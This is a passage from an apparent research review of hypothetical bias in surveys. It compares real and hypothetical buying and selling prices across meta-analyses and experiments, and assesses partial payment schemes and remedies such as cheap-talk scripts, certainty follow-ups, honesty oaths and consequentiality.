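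Later reviews of buying prices are larger. In *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou and colleagues analysed 462 observations from 87 studies and found that respondents overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed 50 papers and found a ratio of hypothetical to actual buying prices of 3.2, with individual ratios between 0.7 and 11.8.

*The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021), the first meta-analysis of hypothetical bias to focus on selling prices, collected 86 comparisons from 21 published and unpublished studies. Most showed no hypothetical bias, or less than is usual for buying prices. Penn and Hu trace the belief in extreme bias to a single study, probably the one with the two outlying ratios. They also ran a field experiment in which people stated a selling price for a container of honey. Prices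 did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical sales.

| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Prices covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 58 from 29 studies | Buying, and 8 selling | Average ratio about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 from 28 studies | Buying | Mean ratio 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 from 50 papers | Mainly buying | Average ratio 3.2 |
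| Atozou and colleagues | 462 from 87 studies | Buying | Average ratio about 2 |
| Penn and Hu | 86 from 21 studies | Selling | Mostly little or no bias |

Penn and Hu's result does not show that unpaid selling prices are generally accurate. The average bias can be close to zero even when many individual results are wrong, if some studies overstate prices and others understate them. A test that finds no significant difference, as with the honey, may also have missed a moderate one.

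The meta-analyses are less informative about what makes the bias larger or smaller. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents chose among listed answers or voted yes or no than when they named an amount. They found weak evidence of more bias for public goods, such as a nature reserve, than for things people can own. They also found more bias among students, but most of the students had answered in groups, so the group setting could be responsible. They warn that such results change with the choice of statistical model, and that economists have no full theory of hypothetical bias to guide that choice.

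*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on a larger set of 131 studies, selected after a review of more than 500 articles. The bias varied with the question format and with whether researchers had used a correction, such as a text that warns respondents about the bias. A later section examines these corrections. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, combined another 77 studies of what people would pay. It compared direct questions about price with indirect ones, in which researchers infer the price from other choices.

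### When payment makes little difference

Payment cannot improve answers that people would have given without it. Many respondents take a survey seriously because they agreed to do it, because they enjoy talking about themselves, or because telling the truth is easiest. In an online experiment with induced values, described in the next section, asks were about as inaccurate with real money as without it.

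*Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) compares three ways of measuring how much people value snacks. In the first experiment, about 180 participants fasted for three hours and then judged 144 snacks in a laboratory at Ohio State University. One group rated how much they would like to eat each snack from 0 to 4, with no payment attached. A second group used the same scale but knew they might receive the higher-rated of two randomly drawn snacks. A third group stated how much they would pay for each snack, from $0 to $4, under the buying version of the BDM method. Everyone then made 300 choices between pairs of snacks, and the researchers counted how often people picked the one they had valued more, which would happen half the time by chance.

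| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid liking ratings | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Liking ratings with a snack as reward | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Buying prices under the BDM method | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The unpaid ratings predicted choices best, and the prices predicted them worst. The order was the same in the online version, with 206 participants in the analysis, but the differences were much smaller. Online, prices did only slightly worse than unpaid ratings (p = 0.048, one-sided) and did not differ significantly from rewarded ratings.

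Prices seem to have been less accurate because they were bunched together, rather than because people were careless, since people took longer over prices than over ratings. In the laboratory, the average price was $1.09 on a scale that went up to $4, and each person's prices varied much less than their ratings did. When two snacks are worth nearly the same to someone, a small error can put them in the wrong order. After Hascher and colleagues removed pairs whose values were within half a point or half a dollar of each other, accuracy in the laboratory was 84.9% for unpaid ratings and 82.4% for prices, and the difference was no longer significant.

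These experiments show that researchers who only want to know which snack someone will choose don't need to pay for ratings. The experiments do not test hypothetical bias in prices, because no group stated a price without payment. The worst-performing group was paid and had to answer in dollars, while the best was unpaid and rated its liking. The two groups that rated their liking differed only in payment, which made no significant difference. But ratings can't replace minimum selling prices, because a researcher can't tell from a liking rating of 3 whether someone would sell the snack for $1 or for $2.

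Unpaid surveys may give reliable comparisons between options even when the prices are inaccurate. Liu, Hou and colleagues, in *Determinants of Livestock Insurance Demand*, had Chinese herders choose between insurance plans, with and without real consequences. When the choices had no real consequences, the amounts that herders seemed willing to pay for some features nearly doubled, but the trade-offs between features other than price hardly changed.

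For a survey experiment, the important question is whether payment changes the treatment effect. Suppose paid respondents ask for an average of $41 to give up an account for a month, or $39 if they first read a text about data leaks. Unpaid respondents ask for $45 without the text and $35 with it, perhaps because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. The text therefore lowers the average ask by $10 in the unpaid survey but by only $2 in the paid one. Comparing overall averages would not reveal this hypothetical bias, because the average is $40 in both surveys.

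To find such a distortion, a researcher has to randomly assign both the text and the payment, then compare the text's effect in the two payment groups. This takes about four times as many respondents as detecting a gap of the same size between two groups, so experiments only just large enough to compare average asks are too small.

### What payment can and cannot remove

A binding sale with an incentive-compatible rule can remove two kinds of error. It gives careless respondents a reason to think, provided the penalty is large enough for them to notice. It also discourages strategic answers, because misstating a minimum price to haggle or to influence a policy can leave respondents worse off. Both effects require respondents to believe that the sale will happen and to understand what they will be paid.

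Making the sale real does not help sellers understand the procedure, and it can make the effects of confusion worse. Sellers who wrongly believe they will receive their own asking price have a reason to inflate it in a real sale, but gain nothing by doing so in an unpaid survey. Their asking prices may therefore be less accurate in a real sale than in an unpaid survey.

Making payment real also does not help people work out what an unfamiliar good is worth to them. Bishop and colleagues describe a University of Wyoming experiment in which participants named the amount they would need to be paid to drink a foul-tasting but harmless liquid. Their first asks with real money were very close to their hypothetical ones, and both were far above what people would pay to avoid the drink. The asks came down only with repeated real auctions, which most surveys cannot offer. After several rounds, they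 no longer differed significantly from the buying prices.

A seller who is unsure what a good is worth may also have a sensible reason to ask for more, since a sale is hard to undo. In the experiments reported in *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, the gap between selling and buying prices generally grew as participants became less certain of the good's value, and it shrank when they could revise the deal afterwards.

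## Paying only some participants

Real sales become expensive in a large survey. Suppose a researcher asks 2,000 people for the least they would accept to stay off their social media accounts for a month, then draws a random price for each person, with every price between $0 and $100 equally likely. If everyone's true minimum is $40 and everyone states it, 60% will sell, at an average price of $70. The researcher will owe them $84,000 and will have to check that 1,200 people stay off their accounts.

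Researchers can reduce this cost by asking each person for several prices but carrying out only one of the decisions, chosen at random. They can also carry out the decisions of only a random fraction of participants, which is known as partial payment or a between-subject random incentive scheme. They can combine the two methods. The table shows what partial payment would save if each participant also received a $2 fee and each check on an account cost $10.

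| | Everyone | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose decision counts | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Expected number of sales | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |
| Payments to sellers | $84,000 | $8,400 | $840 |
| Checks on accounts | $12,000 | $1,200 | $120 |
| Participation fees | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $13,600 | $4,960 |
| Expected loss from asking $50 instead of $40 | 50 cents | 5 cents | Half a cent |

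Most of the saving comes from the step down to 10%, because the participation fees stay the same. At 1%, drawing exactly 20 names is safer than giving each person a separate 1% chance. Drawing 20 names limits the total paid to sellers to $2,000, whereas separate chances might select 30 people.

### Why random selection can keep answers honest

Carrying out just one decision per person saves money, and it also keeps each answer from depending on the person's other answers. If a survey asks for separate prices for giving up Facebook and Instagram, and both sales might happen, the price for one account depends on whether the person also loses the other. An Ohio State University article about the work of two of its economists gives a similar example. If every choice is carried out, somebody who dislikes risk might pick a stock over a safe treasury bill each time, because a portfolio of many stocks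 can be fairly safe. The choices would then show what the person thinks of the portfolio, but not of any single stock.

In *Incentives in Experiments* (2018), the economists Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy showed that paying for one randomly chosen decision is incentive compatible if participants' preferences satisfy statewise monotonicity. Suppose a die decides which of six decisions counts. If you would rather have a mug than a pen, you should also prefer "the mug if the die shows four" to "the pen if the die shows four", as long as the other five results stay the same. A false answer to the fourth question can then only make you worse off, since it changes nothing unless the die shows four. For a broad class of preferences, no other payment rule is incentive compatible.

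The same reasoning applies to partial payment. Let q be the chance that a participant's decision counts, and U(b) the expected payoff from an ask of b under full payment. A participant who isn't selected keeps a good worth v, so the expected payoff is

q U(b) + (1 − q) v

The derivative is q (v − b) f(b), where f(b) is again the probability density of the drawn price. It is zero at b = v for any positive q, so an honest ask is best whether q is 100% or 0.1%. At q = 0 the derivative is zero everywhere, so no ask is better than any other.

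The choice of which participants to pay must not depend on their answers. If participants suspect that the researcher will favour low asking prices, they have a reason to ask for less than their true minimum, because a lower ask makes them more likely to be selected and get the chance to sell at a profit.

Critics of random selection have two objections. The first, a more severe form of Harrison's critique, is that it weakens the incentives. The expected loss from a false ask is already small, and random selection multiplies it by q. If each respondent in the example prices six things, only one of the six decisions counts, and only 10% of people are selected, the expected loss from asking $10 too much falls from 50 cents to less than one cent.

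The other objection is that some people's preferences violate the condition. They may value certainty so much that they choose differently when a decision might not count. Some economists, including Harrison, have therefore argued for asking each participant only one question.

Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested this with 1,003 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. They first made a series of choices, knowing that at most one would count toward their payment. They then learned whether their payment would depend on this first part or on a repeat of one question they had already answered. If it depended on the repeated question, their new answer was certain to count, so the researchers could compare it with the same person's earlier answer.

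Random selection changed the distribution of answers in two of the four decisions Calford and Chakraborty tested. In one pair of lottery questions, expected utility theory predicts that people will choose the riskier option both times or the safer one both times. When one randomly selected decision counted, 59% did so. The estimate rose to 69% when they replaced the distorted answers with answers that were certain to count. Earlier tests, mostly with smaller samples, had mixed results. Three of the four decisions in the 2025 experiment were choices between lotteries and the fourth was a dot-counting task, so it is still unclear how much, if at all, random selection distorts selling prices for ordinary goods.

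Random selection can also fail when one question depends on the answer to another. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question followed by a reward for correctly judging how likely one's answer is to be right. Someone who doesn't know the answer might do best to pick an obviously wrong option and then report, correctly, that it is almost certainly wrong. The same could happen in a survey that pays respondents for predicting whether they will sell, since an absurdly high ask makes the prediction easy.

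### Bids for steak at 10% and 1%

In *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024) examined whether diluted incentives matter in practice by using the BDM method to sell steaks from Criollo cattle to geographically dispersed consumers. In the fully paid group, every decision counted, and the researchers shipped the steaks on dry ice. In other groups, decisions had a 10% or 1% chance of counting, and a last group made hypothetical bids.

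This was a buying task. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experimental plans, participants started with a conventional steak and bid to exchange it for a Criollo steak. The drawn price had a maximum of $4 for some participants and $5 for others. One group read that their decision had a 10% chance of being carried out, and another read that 50 out of 500 people would have their decision carried out, in case the wording made a difference.

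Bids in the groups with a 10% or 1% chance did not differ significantly from those in the fully paid group, while hypothetical bids were higher than those in every paid group. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect hypothetical bias, which makes the first result more convincing.

The penalty for a wrong bid can hardly explain why a 1% chance worked. With prices up to $5, bidding a dollar too high or too low cost a fully paid participant 10 cents on average, but it cost a participant with a 1% chance only a tenth of a cent. If only the expected loss mattered, the 1% group should have bid much like the hypothetical group. Perhaps the possibility of a real exchange is enough to make people think about what they would do with the steak and the money. They may also give a 1% chance too much weight, as people often do with lottery tickets.

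### Cards worth $1 or $3

A larger experiment by two of the same researchers found no benefit from payment. *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) used the selling version of the BDM method with 2,575 members of an American online panel. The study appeared as a working paper in May 2024 and in the journal *Experimental Economics* in 2026.

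Each participant received cards that the researchers would redeem for $1 or $3, as in an earlier experiment by Cason and Plott, and stated the price at which they would sell each card back. The maximum drawn price was $4, $5 or $6. Each participant made six decisions in random order, one for each combination of card and price range.

The researchers randomly varied the chance that a participant's decisions would count. They began with 100%, 50% and 1%, and when these groups did not differ, they added a group with a 0.2% chance and a purely hypothetical one. They also compared five ways of paying the people whose decisions counted:

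- Carry out one of the six decisions at random.
- Carry out all six, with a separate price draw for each.
- Carry out all six, using a single random percentage of the highest possible price.
- Use separate draws for all six, but divide the total payment by six.
- Use the single percentage for all six, but divide the total payment by six.

Only 15.5% of asks exactly matched the card's value, 24.7% were within 5% of it, and 30.9% were within 10%. The next table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of the card's value, for each chance of payment. The group sizes come from slides for a 2023 talk of the same title by Drichoutis and colleagues.

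| Chance that decisions count | Participants | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 531 | 51.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 518 | 52.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 519 | 51.0% | 24% |
| 0.2% | 503 | 49.9% | 25% |
| None (hypothetical) | 504 | 54.9% | 25% |

The payment method made just as little difference, with mean errors between 48.9% and 54.8%. Drichoutis and colleagues compared each of the other 24 combinations of chance and method of payment with a baseline group in which one randomly chosen decision was certain to count, and none differed significantly at the 5% level.

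The value of the card and the price range did matter. The regression results imply the following average asks in the baseline group:

| | Prices up to $4 | Prices up to $5 | Prices up to $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card worth $1 | $1.48 | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| Card worth $3 | $2.71 | $2.92 | $3.17 |

Participants asked for more when the range was wider (a later section examines why). One card was worth $2 more than the other, but the average asking prices were only about $1.25 apart, whatever the range. In the Potsdam experiment, the difference between the two objects shrank by about the same proportion.

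The absence of a payment effect is only limited evidence that payment doesn't matter, partly because even the baseline group had little at stake. Asking $1.48 for the $1 card, with prices up to $4, cost a participant about 3 cents on average if that decision was certain to count, and half a cent if it was one of six. The experiment therefore mostly compared very weak incentives with none. Larger mistakes cost more, though. When all six decisions counted in full, asking $3 for the same card cost 50 cents on average, yet people in those groups were no more accurate.

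The researchers also removed many careless participants by excluding anyone who left an instruction screen within seven seconds or failed both attention checks. They corrected wrong answers to questions about the rule. According to the slides, only 45% of the people who clicked the link completed the study. Payment may have a larger effect in a survey that keeps careless respondents.

Finally, the individual comparisons were not very precise. Each involved about 200 people and had a standard error of around 6 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. The table of errors uses groups five times as large as the individual treatment groups, so its results make a large effect of payment unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

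### The same cards in an auction

In a second experiment, Drichoutis and colleagues replaced the BDM method with a second-price selling auction. In each round, the four members of a group received one card each, worth $1, $1.70, $2.40 or $3. Payment was either certain or hypothetical, and was based on either one random round or the average of all four. The main analysis excludes 209 of the 637 participants, who had to play with at least one computer bidder because too few people were online.

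Payment again made no significant difference. The mean error in the paid groups was within 3 percentage points of the error in the unpaid groups, and these estimates were much more precise than those for the BDM method.

| | BDM method | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ask minus card value | +29 cents | −16 cents |
| Mean error, as a share of card value | 51.9% | 17.4% |
| Asks exactly right | 15.5% | 20.0% |
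| Asks within 10% of card value | 30.9% | 42.9% |

Participants in the auction were far more accurate than those in the BDM experiment. Part of the gap may come from the cards. Half of the BDM cards were worth only $1, so an error of a few cents was a large percentage of their value. The researchers also recruited the two samples separately instead of assigning people to a method at random. They suggest that a random price may be harder to reason about than other sellers' asking prices, or that mistakes may cost more in the auction, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

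### Why payment mattered for steaks but not for cards

The different results are unlikely to be due to different participants. According to the registry entry, the plan was for the same people to sell the cards and then bid for the steak in a single survey. The sample, screening and basic procedure were therefore much the same, and everyone had practised with the cards before bidding.

A more plausible explanation is that the goods differ. A card that the researcher will redeem for $3 is worth $3 to anybody. Its owner does not have to imagine using it, cannot show good taste by asking for more, and has no private opinion about it to exaggerate, so most of the motives that distort hypothetical answers are absent. The remaining errors come mainly from confusion about the rule, careless arithmetic and the influence of the price range, and a few cents do little to correct them. The value of a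 steak depends on the buyer, who has to imagine both eating it and giving up the money. When the question is hypothetical, it is easy to neglect the money.

If this is right, the card experiment shows that small payments don't correct misunderstanding, but it provides little evidence on whether they improve answers about goods whose value only the respondent knows. A researcher studying how much people would accept to leave a social media account should then give more weight to the steak study.

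Two earlier experiments tested the explanation directly by comparing goods with induced values to goods that participants had to value themselves. Murphy, Stevens and Yadav (2010), in *A Comparison of Induced Value and Home-Grown Value Experiments*, used the BDM method for private goods and yes-or-no votes for other goods. They found hypothetical bias only when participants supplied their own values, and suggested that it arises when people form a value rather than when they report it.

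Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2011), in *Do people always pay less than they say?*, reached the same conclusion with second-price auctions in France. In one experiment, 108 students in Paris and Lyon bid for tokens with induced values, and real and hypothetical bids were similar. In the other, 36 students bid to "adopt" a dolphin by donating to the conservation charity WWF, and hypothetical bids were substantially higher than real ones.

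The dolphin experiment had only 18 students in each condition, and the two goods differed in more than who set their value. A donation to protect dolphins, unlike a token, also gives people a chance to look generous. Part of the gap between hypothetical and real bids could also come from real bids that were too low. Jacquemet and colleagues found that some hypothetical bidders ignored their budget limits, but also that some real bidders seemed to bid zero just to get out of the auction.

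Other results fit the explanation less well. Jacquemet and colleagues mention an auction experiment in which Cherry and others (2004) found a large hypothetical bias even with induced values, although only four bids caused it. They also cite Ehmke, Lusk and List (2008), who ran the same vote about bottled water in four countries. Americans overstated what they would pay, while participants in China and Niger tended to understate it. Penn and Hu found no significant bias in selling prices for honey, which has no induced value. When people must value a good for themselves, hypothetical bias seems to become possible, but it is not guaranteed and can go in either direction.

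All of these direct tests used buying prices or votes. For selling prices, the best support comes from comparing separate experiments, in which payment changed what people in China asked for their livestock but not what Americans asked for cards. The steak bids do not show that a 1% chance is enough for sellers.

A researcher can check this within a survey by guaranteeing that the decision will count for a random subset of respondents. In the social media example, paying 100 of the 2,000 people in full would cost about $4,800. If asks typically vary by about $30 around their average, the researcher could reliably detect a difference of $9 or more between this group's average ask and everyone else's. To detect a gap of 12%, as in the livestock experiment, the researcher would need to pay about 380 people in full, which would cost about $18,000.

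## Reducing the bias when a real sale is impossible

Researchers can't pay even a few participants in full unless those participants have something they can sell. Residents can't sell their individual shares of a city's clean air, consumers can't give up a product that doesn't exist yet, and voters can't lawfully sell their votes. Partial payment is the better choice wherever a sale is possible, but in these cases researchers have to change the question or adjust the answers. They designed most of these remedies to correct buying prices, which people usually overstate, so most of them lower the answers.

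### Warning respondents about the bias

In a cheap-talk script, the researcher tells respondents that people usually overstate what they would pay when payment is hypothetical, and asks them to answer as if they really had to pay. The name comes from game theory, where cheap talk means non-binding communication.

Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, had groups, many of whose members were students, vote on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a good cause. Everyone had to pay if more than half voted yes in a real vote, but nobody paid in the hypothetical votes. Some of the hypothetical groups also heard a script of about five minutes, in which the experimenter told them that 45% of people had voted yes in earlier hypothetical votes but only 27% in real ones. The experimenter suggested that a hypothetical yes mostly expresses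 a wish for good things to happen, and reminded them that money given to this cause could not be spent on groceries or a film.

| Share voting yes | Hypothetical | Real | Hypothetical with script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land conservation in Georgia | 42.6% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Guide to polluted wells in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| Walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 21.6% | 24.5% | Not tested |

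The votes with the script did not differ significantly from the real votes for any of the three causes. But only 33 people heard the script about the rainforest, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The experimenter may also have practically told participants the right answer. When Cummings and Osborne removed the percentages from the Albuquerque script and mentioned only the direction of the bias, 33.9% voted yes, almost the same as before. So participants were not just copying a number, though they may still have wanted to please an experimenter who had told them that people say yes too often.

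The same experiments included a remedy for researchers who can't trade the good they are studying but can trade a different one. Participants voted hypothetically on one cause, voted on it again with real money, and then voted hypothetically on a second cause. In that last vote, 28.2% supported the Georgia land and 22.4% the Albuquerque guide, and neither share differed significantly from the share in the real vote on the same cause.

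Cheap talk became popular after Cummings and Laura Taylor published an article on it in 1999, but later results were mixed. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) lists eight estimates of its effect. The script eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and overcorrected in one. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) combined 67 studies and found that scripts lower stated values by about 20% on average. Someone who had stated twice their true value would still be 60% too high after a 20% cut.

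The script's effect also seems to depend on who hears it and how recently. *A comparison of approaches to mitigate hypothetical bias* (Champ, Moore and Bishop, 2009) found that the script worked only on inexperienced people. In *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2014) asked an online panel of Ohio residents to choose between policies against algal blooms in Lake Erie. Respondents paid more attention to price right after the script, but the effect faded as they made more choices.

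Online respondents can also skip a block of text. In a hotel survey, Penn and Hu (*Videos Improve Attention and Cheap Talk in Online Surveys*) found that a video lowered stated values more than a written script did. But adding a comprehension question to the written script also lowered them. The study compared hypothetical answers with each other, so the lower values were not necessarily more accurate.

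### Discounting unsure answers

Someone who is unsure about a purchase may say yes to a hypothetical offer but turn down a real one. In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks people who said yes how sure they are, and counts the unsure ones as no.

Champ and colleagues compared the certainty follow-up and a cheap talk script with actual payments. Both methods gave average values consistent with the actual payments. The distribution of answers was also similar to that of actual payments at every price with the certainty follow-up, but only at some prices with the script.

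The researcher has to choose a cutoff for how certain a respondent must be before a yes counts. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, a 2023 meta-analysis, treats this choice as an advantage over cheap talk, which has no cutoff to adjust. But the choice also makes it easy to find a cutoff that appears to work once the real results are known. If 60% say yes in the survey and 40% pay in reality, a researcher who tries enough cutoffs will find one that brings the survey close to 40%, even if certainty has nothing to do with who would pay. A cutoff is convincing only if the researcher chose it in advance, and when nobody can buy or sell the item, there are no real results to base that choice on.

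Koford's *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make* adjusted for respondents' certainty when estimating what people would pay for higher education, and the values fell to between a quarter and a third of the original estimates. Without real payments for comparison, nobody can tell whether the adjustment removed a severe bias or discarded many honest answers.

### Swearing to tell the truth

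An honesty oath is meant to work by making people feel bound by their promise to be truthful. In *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2013) asked bidders to sign a form before a second-price auction, swearing on their honour to answer honestly throughout. With the oath, the highest bids in the hypothetical auction for dolphin adoptions were lower, and positive bids replaced the zeros that people had used to opt out. An earlier version of the paper (2009) reports that, with induced values, hypothetical bidding under oath outperformed real bidding, whether or not the real bidders had taken one.

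According to Loomis, a later replication also eliminated the bias among students. The wording of the oath may matter. IESE Insight describes a large experiment in which participants earned money from a sorting task and reported their income for tax. An oath raised the share of income they reported by 3.9 percentage points on average, and by 8.5 points if it specifically mentioned reporting income from the task honestly. A survey oath might therefore work better if respondents promise to state the lowest payment they would really accept, rather than promising honesty in general. But the participants in the experiment knew their income, while someone who has never thought about the value of a wetland has no figure in mind to report, so an oath can at most make them try harder to work one out.

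### Asking what other people would do

In inferred valuation, respondents predict what others would pay instead of saying what they would pay. The idea is that people exaggerate their own generosity to look good, but have no such reason to exaggerate a stranger's. If respondents base the prediction partly on their own feelings, it may be closer than a direct answer to what they would pay with real money. Loomis reports that the method eliminated hypothetical bias in two laboratory experiments by Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood.

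The method corrects only for respondents' wish to look good. Respondents who overlook what else the money could buy may also overlook it when predicting other people's choices. Predictions can also be wrong because people know little about each other, especially when nobody has ever traded the good.

### Questions with a believed consequence

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, asked how a self-interested person would answer a survey that might influence a decision. Consequentiality is the respondent's belief that the answer may affect an outcome they care about. Economic theory can predict when an honest answer is in the respondent's interest only if they hold this belief, because otherwise every answer is equally good for them.

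Suppose a city asks residents whether they would accept $50 each in return for the closure of a public swimming pool. Let v be the least a resident would accept and p the payment on offer. The resident believes that the pool will close with probability Y if they answer yes and N if they answer no. The expected gain from answering yes instead of no is

(Y − N)(p − v)

If answering yes makes closure even slightly more likely, the resident's expected gain from a yes is positive when the payment is above their minimum and negative when it is below. An honest answer is therefore best however small the resident's influence is, just as it is under partial payment when there is any chance of being selected.

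An open-ended question, by contrast, can give people a reason to misstate their minimums. Suppose the city asks residents the least they would accept to have the pool closed, and will close it and pay everyone $50 if the average answer is below $50. A resident whose minimum is $40 gains $10 from closure and should answer $0 to pull the average down. A resident whose minimum is $60 should name a very large sum to push it up. The answers show which side of $50 people are on, but not their minimums. The BDM method avoids this problem by drawing a price for each seller separately, but a city can't close a pool for some residents and leave it open for others.

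Two further conditions are that the respondent votes on a single proposal and that the outcome binds everybody. If there are several proposals, a respondent may do better by abandoning a favourite that has little chance of winning. A survey about voluntary donations doesn't meet the second condition, as Loomis explains, because people can say yes to get a fundraising campaign started and then give nothing.

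Respondents also have to believe that a yes vote raises the chance of the project and the chance of having to pay for it by the same amount. Suppose a project is worth $20 to someone and would cost them $30. If they think a yes vote adds 50 percentage points to the chance of the project but only 25 points to the chance of having to pay, the vote brings them $10 in expected benefits and $7.50 in expected costs. They should therefore vote yes, even though the project costs more than it is worth to them.

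The most natural test is to compare a survey with a real referendum that follows it. Loomis describes one in Massachusetts about a property tax for open space and historic preservation. In the actual vote, 53.5% were in favour, compared with 50.7% of all survey respondents and 57.4% of those who thought the survey would have consequences. Counting only those who believed in the survey's influence would therefore have made it slightly less accurate. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau compared field decisions that ranged from binding to having no direct financial consequences. They concluded that surveys can get truthful answers if respondents see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. In the formula any chance is enough, so people may need a stronger belief to take the question seriously.

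With this method, each answer shows only whether one person's minimum is above or below one amount, so researchers have to estimate the average from many people's answers to different offers, as Bishop and Heberlein did with the goose permits. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that the resulting estimates of what people would pay can be imprecise and unreliable.

### Comparisons with real payments

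The evidence for some remedies has weakened. According to Quality Assurance Magazine, Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis found that cheap talk reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 41%, certainty follow-ups by 99% and consequentiality by 95%. Recent experiments that tested several remedies side by side found smaller reductions.

In *Comparing Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Penn and Hu (2018) gave University of Kentucky students $5 each and asked whether they would donate $1, $2 or $3 of it to battery recycling. The cheap-talk group read that students in past surveys had overstated their donations. The consequentiality group read that the university's recycling office knew of the study and expected to use the results.

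| Share agreeing to donate | $1 | $2 | $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 32.0% | 32.6% | 19.0% |
| Hypothetical | 66.7% | 40.6% | 46.0% |
| Hypothetical, adjusted for certainty | 59.7% | 35.9% | 38.1% |
| Cheap talk | 55.6% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| Consequentiality text | 52.2% | 45.5% | 57.1% |

None of the remedies came close to the real donations at all three amounts. Each percentage is based on about 70 or 80 students, so differences of up to about 17 points between groups could be due to chance. In most cells, though, the real donations are lower by more than that. Part of the gap may come from the use of donations, since people can benefit from a recycling programme that others pay for.

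Penn and Hu also asked students whether they thought the survey would shape future recycling programmes. Those who thought so were more willing to donate in every group, including the one with real money. People who support a programme may therefore also be more inclined to believe that the survey matters, and restricting the analysis to believers can make the sample less representative. In *Policy Consequentiality in Tourism Discrete Choice Experiments*, by contrast, Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat surveyed 927 French residents and found that those who believed more strongly that the survey mattered were more sensitive to cost, and so gave lower values.

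*Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques* (Penn, Hu and Ye, 2024) compared remedies in the United States and China. Cheap talk and the consequentiality text did not reduce the bias in either country. The certainty follow-up could be effective but sometimes overcorrected, especially in China. *The Efficacy of Seven Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Methods* (Penn, Jiang and Hu, 2025) found that only the certainty follow-up eliminated the bias. Cheap talk and the oath were among the methods that were much less successful.

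### Correction or a general shift

If a script lowers every answer by a fifth, it will look like a perfect correction whenever people happened to overstate their values by 25%. A test that uses only overvalued goods cannot tell such a shift from a real improvement. Other cases can:

- If unpaid answers are already accurate, a correction should leave them alone.
- If they are too low, it should raise them.
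- If people are paid and answer honestly, it should make no difference.

The Atlanta trail was an ideal case for testing whether the script corrects answers or just makes people stingier, because a little over 20% voted for it both with and without real money. With the script, support should have stayed at that level if the script corrects answers and fallen if it just makes people stingier. Cummings and Osborne did not try the script on the trail because there was no bias to remove.

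Penn and Hu's cheap-talk meta-analysis offers some indirect evidence that scripts correct the bias, since scripts worked better where the actual bias was larger. But studies usually measure both the bias and the script's effect against the same unpaid control group. If that group happens to give unusually high answers, both will look large, even if the script shifts all answers equally.

The evidence for the oath is better, because a general downward shift can't turn zeros into positive bids, and because Jacquemet and colleagues used induced values, which let them measure accuracy directly. The certainty follow-up can't pass the second test when the question is about buying, because it can only change a yes to a no. The best evidence for it is that the adjusted answers in Champ and colleagues' experiment matched the real ones at every price, which a uniform shift would be unlikely to produce.

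In a survey experiment, a remedy also needs to correct the estimated effect of the treatment. In the earlier example, a text about data leaks lowered asks by $10 in an unpaid survey but by only $2 in a paid one. A remedy that takes the same amount off every answer would leave the unpaid effect at $10. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that the usual comparisons of average answers do not identify the bias in such effects. Researchers could test a remedy on a similar good that people can actually sell, randomly assigning the text within each of three groups: real sales, hypothetical sales, and hypothetical sales with the remedy. The remedy works if it brings the effect of the text close to its effect in real sales.

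### Tests on selling prices

The tests of certainty follow-ups, oaths and inferred valuation described above all concerned what people would pay. Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz tested consequentiality directly on selling prices in *Can Stated Measures of Willingness-to-Accept be Valid?*. They had 202 university students and staff vote in groups on whether everyone should leave at once or stay another 30 minutes to fill out a questionnaire for $3 each.

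When the vote was binding, 69.4% accepted the $3. When a coin toss decided whether a successful vote would count, 63.9% did, and the difference was not significant. When the vote was hypothetical, 46.8% accepted, so the unpaid answers made people's minimum selling prices look too high. This supports the theory, but a 50% chance that the vote counts is a much stronger consequence than a survey's possible influence on a government, and is closer to partial payment.

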